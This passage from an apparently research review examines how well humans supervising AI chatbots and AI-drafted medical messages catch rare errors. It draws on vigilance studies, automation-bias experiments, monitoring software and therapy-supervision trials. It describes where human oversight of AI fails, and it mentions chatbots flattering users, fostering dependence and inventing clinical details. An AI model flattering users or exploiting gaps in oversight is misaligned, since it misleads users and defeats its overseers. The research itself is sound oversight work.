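A searcher can miss a rare target because she looks at it and decides it is harmless, or because she stops looking before she reaches it. The first kind of miss reflects a stricter criterion, meaning that she needs more evidence before she reports a target. In a chat, a supervisor would make the second kind by reading only the first two sentences of a long reply before moving on.

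The stricter criterion has the most evidence. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change reliably. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than the pooled figure, because smaller studies reported larger effects. In most of the studies, 2% to 5% of displays contained a target, far more than the one message in a thousand assumed earlier.

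People also stop searching early when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that they look at fewer objects per image. Someone who stops early will also report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms, so some of what Caruso and colleagues measured as a stricter criterion may be unfinished searching. Early stopping seems to matter less in moving displays. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) found that it did not explain the misses there, and that people needed a stronger signal before they reacted. A live chat resembles both static images and moving displays, because each reply is a fixed text that a supervisor can stop reading halfway, but new messages keep arriving.

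Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that some misses have a simpler cause. People who had got used to pressing "absent" often pressed it too quickly, knew at once that they had seen a target, and corrected themselves if they had the chance. A supervisor who approves hundreds of drafts could make the same slip, and allowing a few seconds to withdraw an approved message would be an easy precaution. It would not be enough, since later researchers found the effect much harder to remove.

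Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to wandering attention instead. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After one in four displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind-wandering accounted for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets.

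Dewis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that rarity probably also has some direct effect, and two of their results support this. If rare targets make people's minds wander, the two groups should differ during the long runs of displays without a target, but they did not clearly differ there. Mind-wandering also made people slower to answer "absent", whereas rarity made them faster, so boredom cannot be the only reason people give up a search early.

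### From signals to conversations

Almost all of these tasks use signals that a person can recognise instantly. Paavola and Moore, in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (2025), note that the usual search experiment shows still images in separate trials of about two seconds, unlike the work of a lifeguard who watches a pool for an hour. It is even less like following a conversation. In simulated video surveillance, which is somewhat closer, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), a trade-press report.

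Conversations may well hold attention better than a clock does, because they have a story. A supervisor may want to know whether the man with chest pain called an ambulance. If boredom causes most lapses, she should lapse less often. But if she is absorbed in a client's account of a divorce, she could miss a wrong dose in the chatbot's reply. She also has to recognise bad advice in forms she has never seen, whereas people searching for a T know exactly what it looks like.

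We therefore can't assume that a supervisor reading chats will need relief after Mackworth's half hour, or that her miss rate will be 30%. The effect of rarity is more likely than the effect of time to apply to reading chats, because it has appeared with letters, luggage and mammograms, among novices and experts, and does not depend on the signal being brief.

### Emotional fatigue

Supervising mental health chats can be upsetting in a way that watching a clock is not, because a supervisor may read about suicide and abuse for much of her shift. Among the studies here, the closest comparison is with people who take crisis calls. Kitchingman, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, surveyed 110 workers, mostly volunteers, at the national crisis line Lifeline Australia just before a shift, just after it and a week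 later.

The workers took an average of seven calls per shift and spent 115 minutes talking. Suicide came up in 56.5% of calls but was imminent in only 1%. A worker with one shift a week would therefore take a call involving an imminent suicide about once every 15 weeks. Other dangers, such as domestic violence, were imminent in 3.2% of calls.

These workers were looking for something about as rare as the cancers in Evans and colleagues' clinic, but they could ask callers directly whether they were thinking of killing themselves. A silent supervisor has to wait for the user to mention it or for the chatbot to ask.

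Average fatigue rose from 3.0 before the shift to 4.2 after it, on a scale of 0 to 20, and vigour fell from 7.0 to 3.9. Tension halved, perhaps because the workers were relieved to have finished. Everyone who answered scored low for burnout (hopelessness about the job and difficulty doing it well) and for secondary traumatic stress (fear and distress that can come from exposure to other people's trauma).

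This is reassuring about volunteers who work one short shift a week, but it is weak evidence about people who do such work full time, particularly as Kitchingman and colleagues excluded 14 workers who did more than one shift a week. Talking to callers may be harder than reading, because a call-taker has to carry the conversation, or easier, because a call-taker can comfort the caller while a supervisor who only reads may feel helpless. The survey also did not test whether tired workers missed more signs of danger.

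Lifeline has in-shift support workers whom call-takers can consult. Of the 110 call-takers, 15.5% had no contact with their support worker before, during or after the shift, and 46.4% sought no help from anyone in the following week, though some may not have needed any. A service that wants to know how its supervisors are coping would do better to schedule a conversation after each shift than to wait for them to ask for help.

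### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Breaks have the longest record of success. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or a telephone call reduced or removed the decrement, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In 1958 Jenkins interrupted watchers for 30 seconds every five minutes, and they missed far fewer signals and slowed down much less than a group without interruptions. A supervisor watching one chat could take such a pause between exchanges, but a supervisor watching several would need someone else to cover them.

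Mackworth's results also suggest changing watchers about every half hour, but this is harder with a chat than with a clock. A new supervisor would need over 12 minutes to read a conversation of 20 exchanges at the pace assumed earlier, and the conversation would continue in the meantime. It would be better to change supervisors between conversations where possible. Shortening shifts from eight hours to six might spare supervisors some emotional strain, but it would do little about a decline in detection that mostly happens in the first half hour after each break.

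Feedback reduced the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments, but Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every display whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect larger. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was there, so people learn not to expect one. A green tick after each correctly approved message could have the same effect on a supervisor. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that falsely telling people they have missed targets reduces this effect. But in a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of misses made people flag too much. False feedback would also give supervisors good reason to distrust everything else their workplace told them about their performance.

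### Planted cases and second watchers

If people miss rare targets because they expect none, making targets more common should help. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in 2007, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of common targets with feedback raised detection, and that this also raised false alarms. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, by Hopkin, describes a study in which airport screeners did better during a set full of banned objects and kept some of the gain when the objects became rare again. A supervisor might therefore begin her shift with ten minutes of bad transcripts.

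Airports in many countries already test screeners throughout the working day. Software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried the same method on students searching for letters. In one experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68% to 76% without a significant change in false alarms.

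The gain was limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Students searching for both T and O got no better at finding one letter when every planted case contained the other. Planted overdoses might teach a supervisor to catch overdoses without helping them notice a chatbot that is slowly encouraging dependence. Planting also requires many cases. In the 32-student experiment, it doubled the share of displays with a target, from 20% to 40%. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a service would have to add about 110 harmful messages to every thousand to reach even 10%, which is still rare by the standard of these experiments. A short burst of practice looks more feasible.

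The evidence on adding a second watcher is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which two readers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which they did not. In the second study, the pair searched together, so each may have influenced the other. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did no better than a second reader in simulated screening. But two people who have both learned to expect no problems will tend to pass the same doubtful messages.

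Several remedies have failed. Showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Filming them improved detection in general but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Becker and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when Taylor and colleagues stopped asking whether a target was present and instead asked which item looked most like one. People then often picked out the real target. The drawback is that they had to pick something from every image, including the great majority with no target. When other researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the misses returned.

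A supervisor could use that method to review replies after they are sent, but not to decide when to stop a chat. She could choose the most worrying reply from every batch of 50 and pass it to a colleague. The colleague would read 20 replies out of every thousand, and harmful ones would be much more common among them.

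## Experiments in which people check AI messages

Researchers need to know where the errors are to count how many a checker misses. In the search experiments they hid the targets themselves, and since 2025 several groups have similarly planted errors in medical text written by AI. The doctors in these studies missed a larger share of the errors than Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed of the cancers, even though the errors were far more common than the cancers.

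### Doctors checking drafted replies

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online portal messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it, so human approval before sending is already common.

Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this work in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

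Two of the drafts contained false statements. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and the other gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two drafts left out something urgent. In one, a patient described signs of a possible blood clot, and the draft did not treat them as an emergency. In the other, a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft offered general advice about stomach viruses. Five physicians noticed the error in the draft about the child.

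Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, so any difference between omissions and other errors was small. Omissions could still be harder to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there, but four errors and 20 physicians are too few to reveal a moderate difference. The two kinds of error would also need different remedies. Slower reading might catch a misspelt drug, but to catch the blood clot a physician has to work out from the patient's message what a good reply would contain, preferably before seeing the draft's answer.

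Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft exactly as the AI wrote it. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per error changed the wording but left the mistake in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of checking would have wrongly counted those physicians as having checked the draft properly.

Medical Economics reports that 95% of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, although more than a fifth of the drafts contained a significant error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote software, also found misplaced confidence. Participants were about equally confident on every task, but their success at finding defects varied a good deal. Many ran tests and inspected the results but didn't make the one check that would have exposed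 the defect. Supervisors' confidence in their work is therefore poor evidence that they missed few problems.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Eighteen messages make a short session, so the physicians' expectation of good drafts seems a more likely cause than the kind of fatigue Mackworth studied.

 All 20 physicians also worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply.

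Doctors seem to treat drafts more sceptically in real clinics. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, which found that AI drafts often failed to ask follow-up questions. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, the AI suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

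That physician caught an omission, but the pilot studies cannot show how many others were missed, because nobody deliberately put omissions in the drafts. Checking drafts also conflicts with saving time. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the Dartmouth team, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when the doctor edits less than 30% of the content. If he is right, a clinic that adopts drafts to save time benefits most when its doctors make few changes.

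### Not knowing and giving way

A doctor who approves a wrong answer may not know the right one, or may know it and defer to the AI. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these cases by having 46 dermatology physicians answer each question before they saw the AI's answer. The physicians then read that answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

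The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of these, the physician's own first answer was also wrong, and the final answer was never right. In the other 48, the physician started with the right answer and kept it 31 times. The final answer was wrong in 61 of the 92 cases, or about two-thirds. This matches Biro and colleagues' figure, probably by coincidence, since answering exam questions differs from editing letters. In 44 of the 61 failures, the physician had not known the answer to begin with, and warning doctors about automation bias would not have prevented those.

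In 15 of the 17 cases in which physicians gave up a right answer, they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer. Physicians kept their right answer in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought this, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought no source supported the AI. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible, which would make their sources look better and also change more minds. Still, a supervisor should be wary of a chatbot that cites references, particularly when she has no time to open them.

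Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

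Only half the cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the others, the gap on the faulty ones was about 28 points. Some of that gap came from the correct advice the comparison group received on those three cases, rather than from automation bias in the other group. A third group without any AI would have shown how much each contributed. The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

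Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were simple categories rather than fluent paragraphs, but a new supervisor who sees only good replies in the first week gets a similar introduction to the AI.

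The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. At Alan, objecting to one of Mo's messages took more work than approving it, because a doctor who hid a message had to take over the conversation, while approving one took only a rating. A button that holds a message while a colleague looks at it would make objecting easier.

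### What a physician's signature changed

Guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE) is the version of AMIE that interviews patients but leaves all medical advice to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* compares it with human interviewers in 60 scenarios. Actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each interviewer had to collect the patient's history without giving individual advice, then write a case note and a draft message to the patient.

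Experienced physicians then reviewed each transcript, note and message without knowing whether the interviewer was an AI. Independent physicians rated the work before and after the reviewers' edits.

The AI did well before anyone checked it. It covered 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, compared with 52% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 40% for the early-career physicians. Even a good clinician would not ask about every listed symptom. Raters found that the AI followed the rule against individual advice in 90% of scenarios, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and more often than the physicians (72%).

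The overseeing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Their edits improved its diagnoses in 4 scenarios and worsened them in 13, while edits to the early-career physicians' work improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios. The independent raters thought the overseers had not edited g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43% of scenarios.

Signing off did bring some benefits, as overseers consistently removed details the AI had invented and improved its recommendations for follow-up. They can easily catch an invented symptom by comparing the note with the transcript, but to correct a diagnosis they must be right when the AI is wrong. A good draft also has more room to get worse than a poor one, which may explain part of the difference between g-AMIE and the human interviewers. The overseers had no special training in the task, and they may have had reasons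 for their edits that the raters did not share.

The researchers did not plant errors in g-AMIE's drafts, so the study gives no miss rate to compare with Biro and colleagues'. Oversight took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The overseers found the work mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote longer notes than the humans did. In interviews, some also said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate care.

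### Software that marks passages for a reader

If people miss errors in long transcripts, software could show them where to look. In *SafetyScan*, Suffoletto and Preiksaitis (2025) tested a language model that searches AI counselling transcripts for worrying statements by either side. They started with 37 conversations between an AI counsellor and young adults who drank hazardously, all of which human raters had found harmless. They then inserted one worrying statement into a copy of each, such as a mention of suicide, a discriminatory remark or an invented detail about the client's past.

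SafetyScan found 34 of the 37 inserted statements and flagged none of the harmless transcripts. It missed two inappropriate remarks and one treatment recommendation not backed by evidence, all made by the AI counsellor. Suffoletto and Preiksaitis did not consider any of the three a critical safety failure. As at Grow Therapy, software may be better at noticing danger in what the client says than at noticing a poor reply from the AI.

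A perfect score on only 37 harmless transcripts is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 8%, or about 80 false alarms a day in a service with a thousand harmless conversations a day. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because a random statement inserted into a sound conversation is likely to stand out. Inserting a single statement can't reproduce advice that gradually goes wrong.

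The study tested the software without human readers. With its help, a reader might find more problems, or might skim the unmarked text and overlook the three statements the software missed. Doctors in the other experiments often accepted what an AI told them, so the second possibility is worth testing before anyone relies on such a tool.

### Flattery and signs of suicide risk

Flattery is harder to test for than wrong doses or missed diagnoses, which can be checked against a right answer, because a reply that agrees too readily with a user can sound kind. People can still recognise flattery when asked to. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly flattering chatbots as far more flattering than restrained ones. They also saw more uncritical agreement in the flattering chatbots, but this difference was smaller in personal conversations than in moral ones, because even the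 restrained chatbots seemed fairly uncritical in the personal ones.

A supervisor has no questionnaire prompting her to look for flattery, and moderate amounts of it may make her trust the chatbot more. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had people judge replies with five levels of validation. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation at first and fell only when it became excessive. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best. A service that used customer satisfaction to find bad conversations would probably miss flattering ones.

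Users who notice flattery often rely on knowledge a supervisor lacks. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users tested ChatGPT on things they could judge for themselves, such as the quality of their own writing, and others compared its answers with books or other chatbots. A supervisor reading about a client's quarrel with his sister cannot check whether the sister was really unreasonable and can notice only that the chatbot never asked.

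Signs of suicide risk can be just as ambiguous. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with a preset level of risk. About a quarter of their ratings (53 of 208) were below the preset level. The clinicians may have underestimated the danger, or the simulated users may not have expressed it clearly. A live supervisor would face the same difficulty with a real person who hides how bad things are.

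### How far experts agree

Disagreement about what counts as an error hardly affects Biro and colleagues' miss rates, because nobody disputes that a misspelt drug name is one. It matters much more for replies to people in distress. Experts can disagree even on questions that sound factual. While developing g-AMIE, researchers asked three raters whether each of 1,309 conversation turns contained individual medical advice, and agreement was 80%.

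In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians agreed fairly well on how the chatbots handled suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. All three gave the same rating in three-quarters of the judgements. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which occurred in about one in 20 of all paired ratings.

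Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. Agreement on the individual scales ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning psychosis, suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD, but the difference was only about a seventh of a point.

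One of the psychiatrists gave 92% of the replies a 2 for how well the AI respected its limits, because she wanted it to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the AI to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy. When he gave a reply a 4, she almost always gave it a 2.

 Averaging the two would produce a 3, a rating that neither of them believed in.

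The contrast with Bentley and colleagues may be partly statistical, because agreement scores of the kind Jafari and colleagues used fall when the items hardly differ in quality, and most of the replies may have been similarly good. But the forms also differed. People agree more easily on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number than on how empathetic it was, which is a reason to write a supervisor's instructions in terms of specific behaviour.

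Raw agreement can also overstate how well software matches human judgment. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), software and two experts judged 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not. The software agreed with the experts in 78% to 87% of cases, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39. The dialogues came from a collection built around harmful counselling, so software that flagged almost everything would often have been right.

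When a supervisor and the panel grading her disagree about which replies are harmful, she can have a high measured miss rate even if she overlooks nothing. Suppose the panel marks 100 replies as harmful, and an equally competent supervisor would agree about 75 of them. If she catches all 75, her measured miss rate is still 25%. If she overlooks a fifth of them, she flags 60 and her measured miss rate is 40%. Better attention could lower that rate by only 15 percentage points. Removing the other 25 would require her and the panel to agree on what counts as harmful.

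### Checking while the conversation moves

Nearly all of these experiments used fixed text. A doctor could reread a draft and correct mistakes before they reached anyone, and no patient was waiting for the next line. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of AI diagnostic support have used static written cases or structured tasks. In its own experiment, physicians received AI suggestions by voice during a simulated consultation. This is closer to live work, but the physicians talked to the patient themselves and did not have to watch an AI do it.

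Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue images with the help of AI that did not use a language model. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate was about the same under time pressure, but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth. This finding is tentative because it rests on only 38 cases. A supervisor who has to read several paragraphs may also be hampered more by time pressure than someone estimating a number.

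Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they are likely to be in a working service. They appeared in 22% of Biro and colleagues' drafts, in half of the recommendations given to the misled group in Pakistan, and in about 12% of Chanda and colleagues' decisions. If only one message in a thousand is harmful, the low-prevalence effect should make reviewers miss a larger share of the harmful ones.

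Live supervisors have some advantages over the doctors in these simulations. The doctors knew that no patient would suffer if they were careless, and a doctor who has sent a portal reply may not look at it again. Someone watching a chat can notice a mistake one message late and still correct it, especially if the patient's next question shows a misunderstanding. These experiments could not measure how often or how quickly supervisors do this, because the doctors had no conversation to interrupt.

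## Trials of supervisors who watch therapy as it happens

Supervisors of trainee therapists have spent decades looking for ways to correct a trainee during a session without spoiling it. Several groups have compared live supervision with other kinds in randomised trials, all with human therapists.

### Ways of reaching the therapist

Böhm and colleagues explain that when family therapists first used one-way mirrors, the people behind the glass kept their comments until the session had ended. The mirror only let a supervisor watch, so one who wanted to step in sooner had to walk to the room, knock, and speak to the trainee in front of the client.

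*Tablet-Assisted Live Supervision* (Machuca, Johnson and Moro, 2016) describes the later devices as attempts to make live supervision less intrusive. A telephone in the therapy room removed the need to walk between rooms, but it rang mid-session, and the trainee had to stop talking to the client to answer it. Some clients said the calls were disruptive and undermined the therapist's authority.

An earpiece, or "bug in the ear", lets the supervisor speak to the trainee immediately, without a ringing phone and without the client hearing. But the trainee then has to listen to two people and may look glazed. Supervisors may also give too many instructions this way.

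In "bug in the eye" supervision, the supervisor types a short message that appears on a monitor behind the client or on a tablet beside the trainee. The message stays on the screen until the trainee can read it and decide whether and how to use it. Early versions needed a teleprompter or a desktop computer, whose screen clients could sometimes read. Machuca and colleagues used tablets at a university clinic for two years, and they add that the trainee can write back and that the messages leave a record of everything the supervisor advised.

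A supervisor can also be in the room. In the Austrian programme that Böhm and colleagues describe, two instructors and about eight fellow students watch while one trainee treats another for a real problem, and the instructors may step in to prevent a serious mistake. *See One, Do One, Order One*, a plan for a hospital trial, calls for a supervisor to stand at the bedside while a staff member talks to a patient about drinking, smoking or drug use.

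The delays in the table are rough estimates from how each method works, not measurements. They start when the supervisor has decided to act.

| Method | Delay | Who notices | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, with comments afterwards | Until the session ends | Nobody during the session | Nothing |
| Mirror, with a knock on the door | The walk to the room | Everyone | The whole conversation |
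| Telephone | A few rings | Everyone, though the client may hear only one side | The conversation, until the call ends |
| Earpiece | The time it takes to say a sentence | The trainee, and a client who sees the trainee's attention wander | The trainee's listening |
| Text on a screen | Typing time, plus the wait until the trainee looks | The trainee, and a client who can see the screen | A glance |
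| Joining the session | Almost none | Everyone | The conversation, and perhaps the trainee's authority |

With the two quietest devices, the earpiece and the screen, the supervisor can only advise. Nothing changes for the client until the trainee acts on the advice, so the intervention latency includes the trainee's hesitation, and a trainee who ignores the advice leaves the client unprotected. To speak to the client directly, the supervisor has to enter the room.

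In the Boston study of AMIE, the physician could intervene only by coming back onto the call and ending the chat. A chatbot could also let the supervisor send the model a note that the user doesn't see, which could improve the next reply without interrupting the chat. Like a trainee, the model might misread the note or give it too little weight, so the supervisor would still need a way to stop the chat.

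*Empirical research in clinical supervision* (Kühne, Maas and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey by Locke and McCollum of 108 clients whose therapists had live supervision. The clients were comfortable with it, and those who found the supervision helpful and unobtrusive were more satisfied with their therapy.

### What therapists leave out

A supervisor who does not watch therapy sessions usually depends on what the therapist tells her. In 1996 Ladany and colleagues asked 108 trainees what they had kept from their supervisors, and 97% had withheld something. They most often withheld negative feelings about the supervisor, which may not matter much to the client, but 44% had withheld clinical mistakes.

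Therapists also leave things out without meaning to. Eisert, Kühne and colleagues (2025) note in *Practice of therapeutic skills with memory versus video-based self-reflection* that people forget and distort parts of a session when they recall it from memory, and that therapists tend to rate their own competence higher than independent observers do. According to the grant database Grantome, Wain and colleagues (2015) similarly found that drug counsellors' self-reports after supervision did not predict how well they could practise the method they had learned.

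Having therapists watch their own recordings does not fully solve this. Eisert and colleagues had 34 psychology students practise therapy on each other for four weeks and reflect on it in writing, half of them from video and half from memory. The students wrote mostly about what they had done well. Independent raters found no significant difference between the groups in how much their skills developed.

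A supervisor's access to the recording may not improve training either. Eisert and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which students whose supervisors used video became no more competent than students who only described their sessions. Perhaps a good supervisor can teach a beginner something useful even from a partial account. But a partial account can leave the client at risk. If a client mentions a stock of pills and the trainee leaves this out, the supervisor cannot act on it, even if the trainee learns a lot from the supervision hour.

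### Live supervision by telephone

*Training Substance Abuse Clinicians in Motivational Interviewing Using Live Supervision Via Teleconferencing* (Smith, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) compared live supervision with tape-based supervision and with none. Ninety-seven drug-treatment counsellors from 26 community programmes in the New York area attended a two-day workshop on motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing. Afterwards, 33 had no supervision, 32 had five weekly sessions of tape-based supervision, and 32 had five weekly sessions of live supervision.

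In the live sessions, the counsellor interviewed an actor while the supervisor listened by telephone. The counsellor wore an earpiece, as MedPath's *Training Motivational Interviewing* explains. The researchers then rated the counsellors' sessions with real clients up to 20 weeks after the workshop.

Counsellors who received live supervision scored about one standard deviation higher for following the spirit of the method than those who had only the workshop, and about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher for empathy. They also did fewer of the things the method discourages.

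The results of live and taped supervision were much closer. Counsellors with a live supervisor made more reflections (statements that give back what the client has said) for each question they asked. Counsellors with taped supervision made more complex reflections, which add meaning the client had only implied. This difference might arise because a supervisor can stop a tape and help the counsellor work out a better sentence, while one on the telephone may have time only to tell the counsellor to stop asking questions. The trial did not test this explanation.

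The ratings in this trial show that counsellors learned something and still used it with real clients months later. But the supervisors intervened only in conversations with actors, so the trial did not test whether a supervisor listening to a real session would protect the client.

Smith and colleagues concluded that a longer course combining live and taped supervision might bring more counsellors to a high standard, but that the cost and time involved would first have to come down.

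### The German trials

*The effects of bug-in-the-eye supervision on therapeutic alliance and therapist competence* (Weck, Jakob and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which supervisors followed real treatment. Twenty-three trainees were randomly assigned to live supervision by text on a screen or to supervision based on videos of past sessions. They gave 42 patients up to 25 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Kühne and colleagues list six monthly supervision sessions for this trial, so most of the therapy took place with no supervisor watching.

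Two raters who did not know which trainees had live supervision scored 195 videotapes and gave the live group higher marks for competence and for the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient. Both advantages disappeared when Weck and colleagues adjusted for first-session scores. With only 11 trainees in one group and 12 in the other, two or three unusually able trainees could produce such a gap by chance. Patients improved equally under both kinds of supervision.

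*Patients' and therapists' experiences of general change mechanisms* (Probst, Jakob et al., 2018) analysed questionnaires that the patients and trainees in this trial filled in after each session. Patients' views of the therapy and of their relationship with the therapist developed in the same way in both groups. Trainees with live supervision, however, reported a larger increase in how much sessions stirred up the patient's problems and the emotions that went with them. A supervisor may have encouraged them to stay with a painful subject when they would otherwise have changed it.

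Kühne and colleagues also review smaller studies of the same trainees, supervisors and patients. People in these studies generally liked the method, but the trainees' attention was split and some were anxious at first.

Smith and colleagues measured what counsellors retained, but Maaß, Kühne and Ay-Bryson (2023) measured skills in the conversation where the supervisor was helping, which is closer to what a chatbot's supervisor does. They asked 69 psychology students to begin a therapy session with an actor, then do it again. During the second attempt, half of the students had live supervision from a licensed psychotherapist and the rest just practised. Observers rated the supervised students' skills at least 0.9 standard deviations higher.

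The supervised students did not rate their own skills or confidence higher than the other students rated theirs. The gain also probably depends on how much help the students needed. Most had only a bachelor's degree, and beginners have a lot to improve.

### What the reviews conclude

Support for live supervision is stronger than the evidence for it. *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training*, a systematic review by Maaß, Kühne and colleagues (2022), found 138 publications on the subject. 87% were favourable, but more than half contained no empirical research and only eight were randomised trials. In those trials, live supervision did better than no supervision in 78% of comparisons, but better than delayed supervision in only 13%.

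Counting wins in this way can understate differences when trials are small. The eight trials had 339 participants in total, and a trial with 20 people in each group will often miss a real, moderate difference. The 13% therefore does not prove that live and delayed supervision are equally good, but it does show that the favourable publications had little evidence for their claim that live supervision was better.

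Some earlier writers drew stronger conclusions from the same trials. *Topics and techniques in clinical supervision in psychotherapy training* cites three of them, including those by Smith and colleagues and by Weck and colleagues, as showing that live supervision is superior to methods further removed from the session. In Weck and colleagues' trial, the advantage disappeared once they adjusted for the first session. In the third trial, by Carmel and colleagues, it was only marginally significant.

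*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials of all kinds of supervision, live or not. The table gives its estimates in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the estimates that combine all the comparisons. Positive numbers favour the supervision being tested, so a positive number for symptoms means that patients improved more.

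| Outcome | All comparisons | Compared with a passive control, such as no supervision | Compared with another active condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists' competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 | 0.12 |
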